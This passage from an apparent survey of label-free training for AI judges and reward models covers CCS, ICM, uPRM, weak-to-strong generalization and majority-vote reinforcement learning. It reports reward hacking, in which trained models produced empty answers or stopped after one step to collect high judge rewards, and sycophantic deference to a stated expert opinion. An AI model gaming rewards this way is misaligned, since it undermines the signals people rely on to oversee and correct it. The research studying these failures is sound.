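The formula gives higher scores to arguments that are much more probable in context than on their own. An argument with a log-probability of −50 in context and −100 on its own scores −0.5. A stock phrase with values of −50 and −55 scores −0.91, so the more specific argument ranks higher.

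These filters should remove random errors better than systematic ones. A judge with a strong length bias will tend to choose the longer answer in every run, so a majority vote won't correct the bias. The model that writes the arguments also takes the verdict as given, so it can produce a specific argument for a wrong verdict, for example by citing the longer answer's thoroughness.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, GRAM-R² scored 10.1 points higher on the benchmark RM-Bench than a standard reward model and 6.9 points higher than a standard judge that generates its verdict as text. The scores are average accuracies over chat, mathematics, code and safety. The gains combine the effects of written reasons and self-training, so they don't show how much the unlabeled pairs contributed or whether any bias changed.

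### Checking confidence against human labels

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes its measure of confidence from human labels. It trained reward models to predict the preferences of individual users, each of whom had labeled at most 200 pairs. The unlabeled data consists of single answers with no alternative to compare them to, so the model must predict from one score whether a user would like an answer.

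Ordinary reward scores don't support this because, as with COME, Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix their overall level. A model might score the preferred and rejected answers to one request 101 and 100, and those to another request 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the rejected answer to the first request scores far higher than the preferred answer to the second. PerSPL adds a penalty equal to the square of each labeled pair's average score. This pulls the averages towards zero, where both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5.

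PerSPL then fits a calibrator for each user, a function that never decreases as the score rises and estimates how likely an answer with that score is to be the preferred one in the user's labeled pairs. Answers with a high enough probability become positive examples, those with a low enough probability become negative ones, and PerSPL leaves out the rest.

Because the calibrator uses only labeled pairs, enlarging all the scores does not make the pseudo-labels more confident. If every score doubled, the refitted calibrator would give the same probabilities. PerSPL also restarts the reward model from random weights in each round, so mistakes from earlier rounds can carry over only through the labels. However, the calibrator uses the same labeled pairs that the reward model trains on, which can make the scores look more reliable than they would be on new pairs.

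In four settings, unlabeled training with the calibrator but without the score penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users whose labels were used in the main training. With the penalty added, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for those users and by at most 0.6 points for new users.

The benefit also depended on which language models wrote the unlabeled answers. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, PerSPL scored 3.2 points higher than training on the labels alone when the same models had written the labeled and unlabeled answers. The gain fell to 0.7 points when other models had written all the unlabeled answers.

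Xu and colleagues report that their method has higher average accuracy than seven others on four datasets. Accuracy is a poor measure of bias here, and bias is also harder to define, since a particular user may want the model to learn to prefer long answers.

### Finding the first wrong step without labels

Some judges are trained without any human verdicts. One is uPRM, which checks mathematical solutions (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*). A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and uPRM predicts which step contains the first error, if any.

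Its training signal comes from the probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to plus and minus signs placed after the steps. Suppose a solution has three steps. If all earlier steps have plus signs, the model gives a plus sign a probability of 90% after the first step, 40% after the second and 70% after the third. The possible positions of the first error then have these probabilities.

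| First wrong step | Signs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.11 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.25 |

Each position's score is the logarithm of its probability. Gadetsky and colleagues place about 13 solutions in one sequence, so the signs for each solution also depend on the signs for earlier ones. They then train a copy of the model, with a small set of added weights, to choose positions that give a high joint score.

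This score can become very high if every solution gets the same verdict, either an error in the first step or no errors, because the language model continues the pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when these two verdicts make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

They also reward entropy, which is the opposite of entropy minimization. The judge maximizes

joint score + γH,

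where H is the average entropy of its predictions and γ sets the weight of the entropy term. With γ = 1, entropy fell almost to zero by step 400 of 1,000. With γ = 9, the judge remained almost undecided among the positions. With γ = 3, it became more certain gradually. The highest joint score came from the run with γ = 1, in which the predictions had collapsed, so choosing the run with the best score would have selected the wrong judge. Gadetsky and colleagues chose γ = 3 by watching the training curves, which requires no labels.

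The early collapse probably came from scoring solutions together. If the language model scored each solution separately, the best probability for a position with score S would be proportional to exp(S/γ). With γ = 1, this reproduces the probabilities in the table, including 54% for step 2. With γ = 3, the probability for step 2 falls to 34%. Neither value is close to certainty. But when the solutions share a sequence, signs that follow a pattern make later signs more predictable.

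On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM with the original language model scoring each solution separately.

| Problems | Original model | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The figures are F1 scores, which here combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. A judge that approved every solution would score zero, whereas average accuracy could hide that bias. On Omni-MATH, uPRM still found the first error in only 34% of flawed solutions, up from 19%.

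Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM to choose the best of eight solutions. Its choices were correct 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for the same kind of judge trained with human labels. Eight other supervised judges scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes the judges. A perfect judge would have scored 69.1%.

The differences were larger when the judges supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. With the judge trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned within 50 iterations to produce empty or nonsensical answers, which the judge rewarded. This did not happen when uPRM supplied the rewards for that model. But Qwen2.5-7B, trained with uPRM, eventually learned to write one correct step and stop. uPRM judged the step correctly, but it gave these useless answers rewards of 0.94 to 0.99.

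To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another judge on uPRM's labels with ordinary supervised training. Empty answers no longer earned high rewards, but the language model began to write the whole solution as a single step. The labels therefore seemed to matter more than the training method. The analysis revealed weaknesses that a language model could exploit, but it did not measure the judge's preference for individual features such as length or notation.

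### Moral judgments from 4,000 seed labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, trained a reward model to choose the more morally reasonable of two answers. They first labeled 4,000 examples using internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. They trained an initial reward model on these examples and used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000. They then trained the final reward model on the full set, so about 98% of its labels came from the initial reward model.

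The final model was 71.3–75.4% accurate on held-out moral judgments from crowdworkers, close to the accuracy of a version trained on human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues then used each reward model to train a language model. The language model whose reward model was trained without human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons. Both results are averages and do not show which kinds of moral judgment the reward model got wrong.

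The study tested for social bias only in the labels from ICM. The test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people. ICM's labels failed to affirm those rights in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the original language models and 9.9% for their chatbot versions. The result is encouraging for the 4,000 seed labels, but it does not show that the reward model stayed equally fair while labeling the other 195,000 examples.

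### Two judges with the same benchmark score

Another way to train a judge without human verdicts is to create pairs of answers in which one should be worse. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) altered image captions from the web, for example by changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and trained a judge to score the original above the altered copy. The label comes from how they made the pair, so the judge does not reinforce its own verdicts as it would in self-training.

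The judge is a linear head, a weighted sum of features from an intermediate layer of a language model that also accepts images. Training changes only the head's weights. Human labels were used only to help choose the layer. With the largest language model, this judge reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to find the alterations that reduced the match most and least. They trained two heads, each on 15,000 pairs from one of these groups.

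| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, main categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| Judging hallucinations | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Judging reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The heads almost tied on the first benchmark but differed by 6.4 points on hallucinations (claims the image does not support) and by 6.6 points in the other direction on reasoning. This can happen because the linear head's weights depend on the average feature difference between originals and altered copies, and pairs the head still ranks wrongly have more influence. Training on different alterations therefore produces different preferences, even if the heads score the same on one benchmark.

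Li and colleagues also measured a length bias. About two thirds of the altered captions were the same length as the originals, and the rest were about 5% shorter. In one benchmark category that depended heavily on length, the head on the 2-billion-parameter language model scored 99.8%, while the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 19% because the relationship between its scores and length had reversed. Including this category put the smaller judge ahead overall, 70.8% to 65.9%, but the larger judge led 65.8% to 60.2% in the other five categories.

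Less carefully constructed pairs produced stronger shortcuts. When the worse caption always came from another image, a head reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained language model. In another test, the head learned to prefer human captions to captions written by a language model. It scored 36% on the benchmark, below chance, and chose captions with more hallucinations.

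Li and colleagues finally trained a head on the language model's own mistakes, which automatic checks had identified. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% of the earlier head on the 2-billion-parameter model. But when it chose from 16 captions for each image, the share of captions that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 points lower than in the language model's default output. The heads trained on altered captions had produced no such improvement.

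## Searching for truth with confidence and consistency objectives

Self-training starts from the verdicts a judge already gives, so it can repeat the errors in them. Some researchers have instead looked inside language models for what the models have learned about truth, which may not show in their written answers. The objectives used in this work reward confidence, as entropy minimization does, but most also require consistency, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers hoped that few features other than truth would meet both requirements.

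### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". A language model processes both texts, and CCS records its activations, the internal numbers it computes at the end of each text. Without changing the language model, CCS then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the text is true.

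Before training the probe, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". Otherwise, the probe could detect which word came last.

If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, the loss for one question is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence and is zero when at least one probability is zero. Each term alone has a useless solution that the other penalizes.

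| Probe's answer | p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both versions false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probably yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probably no | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As with entropy, a confident wrong answer has the same loss as a confident right one. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure. This requires labels, but they also outlined a way to determine the direction without them.

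Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. In one test, starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%. However, Burns and colleagues found that starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

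If the CCS loss were applied to a reward model, only its confidence term would have any effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to 1, so the consistency term is always zero. The remaining loss is (1 − p)², where p is the judge's confidence in its preferred answer. The size of its gradient with respect to the margin, the difference between the two answers' scores, is 2p(1 − p)². This is 0.25 at a near-tie, 0.11 at a margin of 1 and 0.004 at a margin of 3. Like hard pseudo-labeling, this loss has the strongest effect on the pairs where the judge is least confident.

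The consistency term is more useful for a judge that reads both answers together, because it penalizes position bias. It has no effect on a preference for longer answers, which stays the same in both orders.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and give the "No" version the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, as low as a perfect truth detector's.

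They also proved a version for probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be made to give any list of desired answers, without changing its loss, by replacing its probability p with 1 − p in both versions of every question where it disagrees with the list. This result uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

These proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a weighted sum of activations can represent every one of them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues argued that the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, and tested this by adding features of their own.

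One experiment involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of every unsupervised method fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler methods detected the added word instead: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts them into clusters. In many of 50 runs with different starting weights, CCS identified the word with 100% accuracy.

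A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. One sentence was enough to cause this in two of the language models. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times for a third, which had been further trained to follow instructions.

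In another experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question at hand. It showed her sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she opposed capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies while still doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods found something else because it was more prominent. The consistency term also seems to contribute little. CCS and PCA often gave the same answers, even though PCA has no consistency term. In the original tests by Burns and colleagues, PCA scored 70.1%, about one percentage point below CCS.

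Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. A probe could have got the same result by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. Either explanation would be a problem for a judge, because its verdict would depend on something other than the quality of the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether better consistency tests could solve the problem. Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model must represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe to predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

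### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which produced the seed labels for the moral reward model described earlier, adds another requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. The score of a set is

U = α·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions,

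where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate the first part, called mutual predictability, a language model reads all the labeled examples except one and predicts the missing label. The result is highest when the model confidently predicts every label in the set. The second part counts violations of simple rules, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being true.

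Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with their reverses. The rule against contradictions allows four ways of labeling these statements. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well because both labels follow from one concept. Marking lying and hacking as more harmless would also follow from one concept, but that concept fits the word "harmless" badly.

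Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search continues. Because ICM can revisit earlier labels, starting with eight wrong ones lowered its accuracy only moderately.

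The next table gives the test accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from different sources. The CCS figures are for probes on the same kind of model, using the best layer and direction.

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
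| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The last column uses correct labels for the first two tasks and single human annotations for the third, which is the closest to ordinary judging. On the third task, ICM beat the human labels, while CCS was barely better than chance. The test labels for this task came from a majority vote of four people, so they were more reliable than the human training labels.

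To test whether the models were simply good at ignoring bad labels, Wen and colleagues made another set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its errors placed at random. These labels worked substantially worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are probably ones the model already tended to make, and training on those labels wouldn't correct them.

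Without the rule against contradictions, ICM was only moderately less accurate at judging whether answers were true. But when it compared two responses without the rule, it almost always gave every example the same label, because a set of identical labels is very easy to predict.

### Where ICM falls short

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave a language model pairs of poems, with the word "sun" in only one poem of each pair, and asked which was better. ICM did no better than chance, which was unavoidable because nothing in the task revealed the preference. The same limit applies to any judge whose developer wants it to apply an unusual standard.

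A similar problem could arise with a common but unwanted standard, such as favoring the longer response. If every label in a set follows that standard, a language model may be able to predict each label from the rest, and the set contains no contradictions. ICM would then choose between labels based on length and labels based on quality according to which set the model could predict more confidently.

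Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models on 5,000 pairs of responses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM-trained reward model was slightly better than one trained on the same number of human labels. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM-trained model was worse on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on human labels reached 66%.

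The researchers then trained two chat assistants, each with a Sonnet reward model. One of the reward models had been trained without human labels. The two assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained with the label-free reward model was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison could miss any bias the reward models shared.

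For this larger experiment, ICM resolved contradictions with a simpler rule. It kept the label the model was most confident about and changed the conflicting labels to match. If a judge is 95% confident in a wrong verdict when it sees two responses in one order, and 60% confident in the right verdict when the order is reversed, the rule makes both verdicts wrong, so the judge becomes more consistent but less accurate.

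### Letting a student disagree with its teacher

A confidence objective can also help a model ignore errors in the labels it receives. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small language model to stand in for the people. The researchers trained this "weak supervisor" on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the "strong student", on those labels.

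Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student reaches 75% but would have reached 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers nothing. To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions:

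L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the student's probability for one of two classes, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for matching a label. The weight α rises from zero over the first 20% of training, so the student begins by learning from the supervisor. It reaches 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

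Training with this loss is equivalent to training on one mixed label, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the student gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct and the supervisor gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75 and the student's prediction rounded to 1, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement with the supervisor. This helps if the student is right, but the mixed label would be the same if the supervisor were right.

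Burns and colleagues set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half the predictions in each batch round to 1, rather than fixing it at 50%. This stops the student from putting everything in one class. It suited their language tasks, where they had roughly balanced the two classes. If 90% of the answers in a batch were correct, the same rule would still mark half the batch wrong, so at least 40% of the rounded labels would be errors. When the classes are unbalanced, they advise using the supervisor's predictions to estimate what proportion should round to 1. The balancing made little difference for most tasks but helped significantly in a few.

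They also tried simpler losses that only moved predictions away from 50%, including entropy minimization. These losses generally did worse than the mixed label when used to train the whole model, and gave negative results when the classes were highly unbalanced or the batches were not rebalanced.

In the 2023 experiments, the confidence term had its greatest effect when the supervisor was smallest and the student largest. Across 22 language tasks, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. When the student was small, however, the confidence term made results slightly worse, presumably because the student had less knowledge of its own.

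### Weaker results for reward models

The same paper included a task much closer to training a judge, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data.

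The best method for this task was to train the student first to generate the responses in the dataset, without telling it which ones people preferred. This outperformed the confidence term and increased the share recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the most accurate point brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but finding that point required correct labels. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling was so much harder than the language tasks. One possibility is that many pairs of responses are nearly tied, so the student has no firm knowledge it can use to correct its supervisor.

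Later work changed how the student uses the supervisor's confidence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) swaps the student and supervisor in the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the ordinary loss pushes the student's margin by f_w − f, while the reverse loss pushes it by m_w·f(1 − f). Here f and f_w are the probabilities the student and supervisor give the positive class, and m_w is the supervisor's margin.

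If the student is 90% confident and the supervisor gives 50%, the ordinary loss lowers the student's confidence with a push of −0.4, while the reverse loss doesn't push it at all. If the student is undecided, a 95% label from the supervisor pushes it 9 times as hard as a 55% label under the ordinary loss, and about 15 times as hard under the reverse loss. With the reverse loss, the student therefore learns relatively more from the supervisor's confident labels, including the wrong ones.

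The reverse cross-entropy is also a measure of how far the student is from its supervisor plus the entropy of the student's predictions. Minimizing it therefore includes entropy minimization, and the supervisor's labels influence which answers the student becomes confident in. In most of the settings Yao and colleagues tested, reverse losses worked better than ordinary ones. They also proved that with one reverse loss, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two models disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the final layer and that some setting of that layer would give the correct answers.

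Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed those assumptions. Their bound has the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + residual.

For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that students with lower-entropy predictions are more likely to outperform their supervisors. They also found that combining the ordinary and reverse losses consistently improved results. However, the residual depends partly on how far the student is from the correct answers, so a developer can't calculate it without labels. A confident student that disagrees with its supervisor may be better or worse than that supervisor.

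### Three conditions that standard tests leave out

Most tests of unsupervised methods use clean, balanced datasets in which every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting. In bootstrapped prompting, a language model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels as a guide. The method is related to ICM and has similar label accuracy, but uses less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization by training probes with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

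Canavan and colleagues used the first dataset to test the effect of salient features, meaning those prominent in the model. Each example contained two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and the task was to say which was more correct. The researchers added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. The other versions changed the solution's punctuation or verb tense.

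| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |

An arbitrary change in tense did little harm, but an apparent expert opinion led the methods to follow that opinion instead of the mathematics. This is worrying for AI judges because real requests often state what the user or some authority believes.

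Explicit instructions often failed to help. In another dataset, each political statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a set of online comments, most methods detected general toxicity about as well as sexual content or better, even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

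The earlier paper *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing such distractions by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, so that the feature separating the clusters has less influence. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with a professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

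### Unbalanced data

The next test varied the share of correct mathematical solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution was correct than when the data was balanced, because of their normalization. Both methods group the versions that call a solution true separately from those that call it false, then subtract each group's average to remove the effect of the last word. When every solution is correct, the first group contains only right statements and the second only wrong ones, so the subtraction also removes much of the information about truth.

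CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as they had with balanced data, although by the same reasoning this training should have been just as harmful. Canavan and colleagues describe the result as surprising. On a separate monitoring task, most methods generalized poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind.

A developer can prevent such an imbalance by showing the judge every pair in both orders, but only if the judge compares answers instead of marking them one at a time.

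### Questions without a right answer

The third test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores and incorrect ones very low scores, with the opinions in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½V_m / (½V_m + ½V_p + ¼d²),

where V_m and V_p are the variances of the mathematical and political scores, and d is the difference between their averages. The measure approaches 1 when the mathematical scores are widely spread and the political ones all lie at their center. It equals 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

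Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. The methods were therefore about as confident about opinions as about mathematics, even though some of them ranked a correct mathematical solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

A low value can also occur when a method separates the datasets instead of separating true from false. CCS partly did this, giving the mathematical and political examples different average scores. Bootstrapped prompting was a clearer case of overconfidence, since it did well on the mathematics but also gave the opinions extreme scores. A probe trained with labels, with a target of 50% for political opinions, showed that better results were possible.

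For a judge that compares answers, the closest equivalent to these opinions is a pair of equally good answers. A method that can't distinguish an opinion from a wrong calculation will probably also pick a winner between two equally good essays.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would track truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. They used either random probes or the leading PCA directions, usually well over 100. A simple version reverses any probe whose answers differ from the group's on more than half the examples, then adds up the scores. This can still fail if most of the probes share a bias, because the method will then reverse the probes that don't share it.

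The other remedy used labels from an easy task to guide the search on the hard one. They trained some probes jointly on the CCS loss for hard examples and a labeled loss for easy examples. In the ensembles, they also gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. Under their formula, a probe that ranks 80% of easy pairs correctly gets about seven times the weight of one that ranks 60% correctly.

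These remedies brought partial improvements. Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning when the prompt specified accuracy. But one of them ranked mathematical solutions poorly in the test with political opinions, and no method did well on all three challenges. An unbalanced hard dataset can't affect probes trained only on easy labels, but these probes depend on the easy and hard tasks sharing the same notion of truth.

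Canavan and colleagues did not test the confidence loss from weak-to-strong generalization or methods that retrain the whole language model, so those might do better or worse. They also consider the mixture of mathematics and politics unrealistic, because the two kinds of text are so easy to tell apart. However, the tests gave the fully unsupervised probes an advantage, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which direction meant "true", which a developer without labels could not do.

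They suggest that a developer could use a rough classifier to estimate the labels and rebalance the data before training. But a salient feature could mislead that classifier too, and the rebalanced data would then hide the error.

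## Language models rewarded for confidence or majority agreement

Most recent experiments with sharpening train language models to answer questions, usually in mathematics, rather than to judge other models' answers. The results may also apply to judges, because a judge answers the question of which response is better. But this is an inference, and it is weakest where a verdict is unlike the result of a calculation. The models are also fairly small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

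Developers who have the correct answers can train a model by giving each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The experiments replace this reward with one based on the model's own confidence or on how often it gives the same answer.

### Large gains without labels

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 math problems without their answers. One version directly minimized the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on solutions it had just written. Another used reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. They trained a separate model the same way on 25,000 programming tasks. The table compares the results with those of GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which used the correct answers.

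| Training | Correct answers used | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Direct entropy minimization | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reward for low entropy | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |

The entropy reward did slightly better than GRPO and came within a point of RLOO. However, Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run, a step that normally requires labels.

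The gains also depended on the model and the task. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training with correct answers raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the entropy rewards raised it to at most 41.6%. In another task, the model read some statements about a person's values and predicted whether that person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterward. This task is closer to judging than mathematics is, because the right answer depends on what somebody prefers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence reflected broad values from its original training, which did little to help it predict an individual's values.

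*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement instead of low entropy. The method samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The model trains on the same questions it is later tested on, but without their solutions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

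| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (difficult competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The trained model also did better than the original model's majority vote. On one set of competition problems, He and colleagues found that a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, its score could not have passed that of the original vote.

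### Why a wrong vote can still give right rewards

On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 7, and the model answers 5 three times, 7 once, and six other wrong numbers once each. Because 5 is the most common answer, it becomes the label. The three 5s are wrongly rewarded and the 7 wrongly gets nothing, but the other six answers correctly get nothing, so 60% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. On AIME, the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the original model's responses, so most wrong answers did not match the wrong label.

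When a judge chooses between two responses, a wrong majority verdict makes every reward for that pair wrong, because the wrong verdicts earn a reward and the correct ones earn nothing. Lucky hits, in which a wrong answer goes unrewarded because it differs from the wrong majority answer, can't occur with only two options. So if the majority verdict is right on 37% of pairs, the rewards are also right on 37% of pairs.

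Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases because wrong answers can be spread over only a few options. Across the six models in the main comparison, changes in GPQA scores ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points, much smaller than most of the changes in mathematics scores. The models may also have been too weak at science for their votes to be useful. Even within MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

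### How each step multiplies the odds

He and colleagues, in the 2026 study that traced these methods back to entropy minimization, worked out what majority rewards do to the answers to a single question. Training maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(new model, current model),

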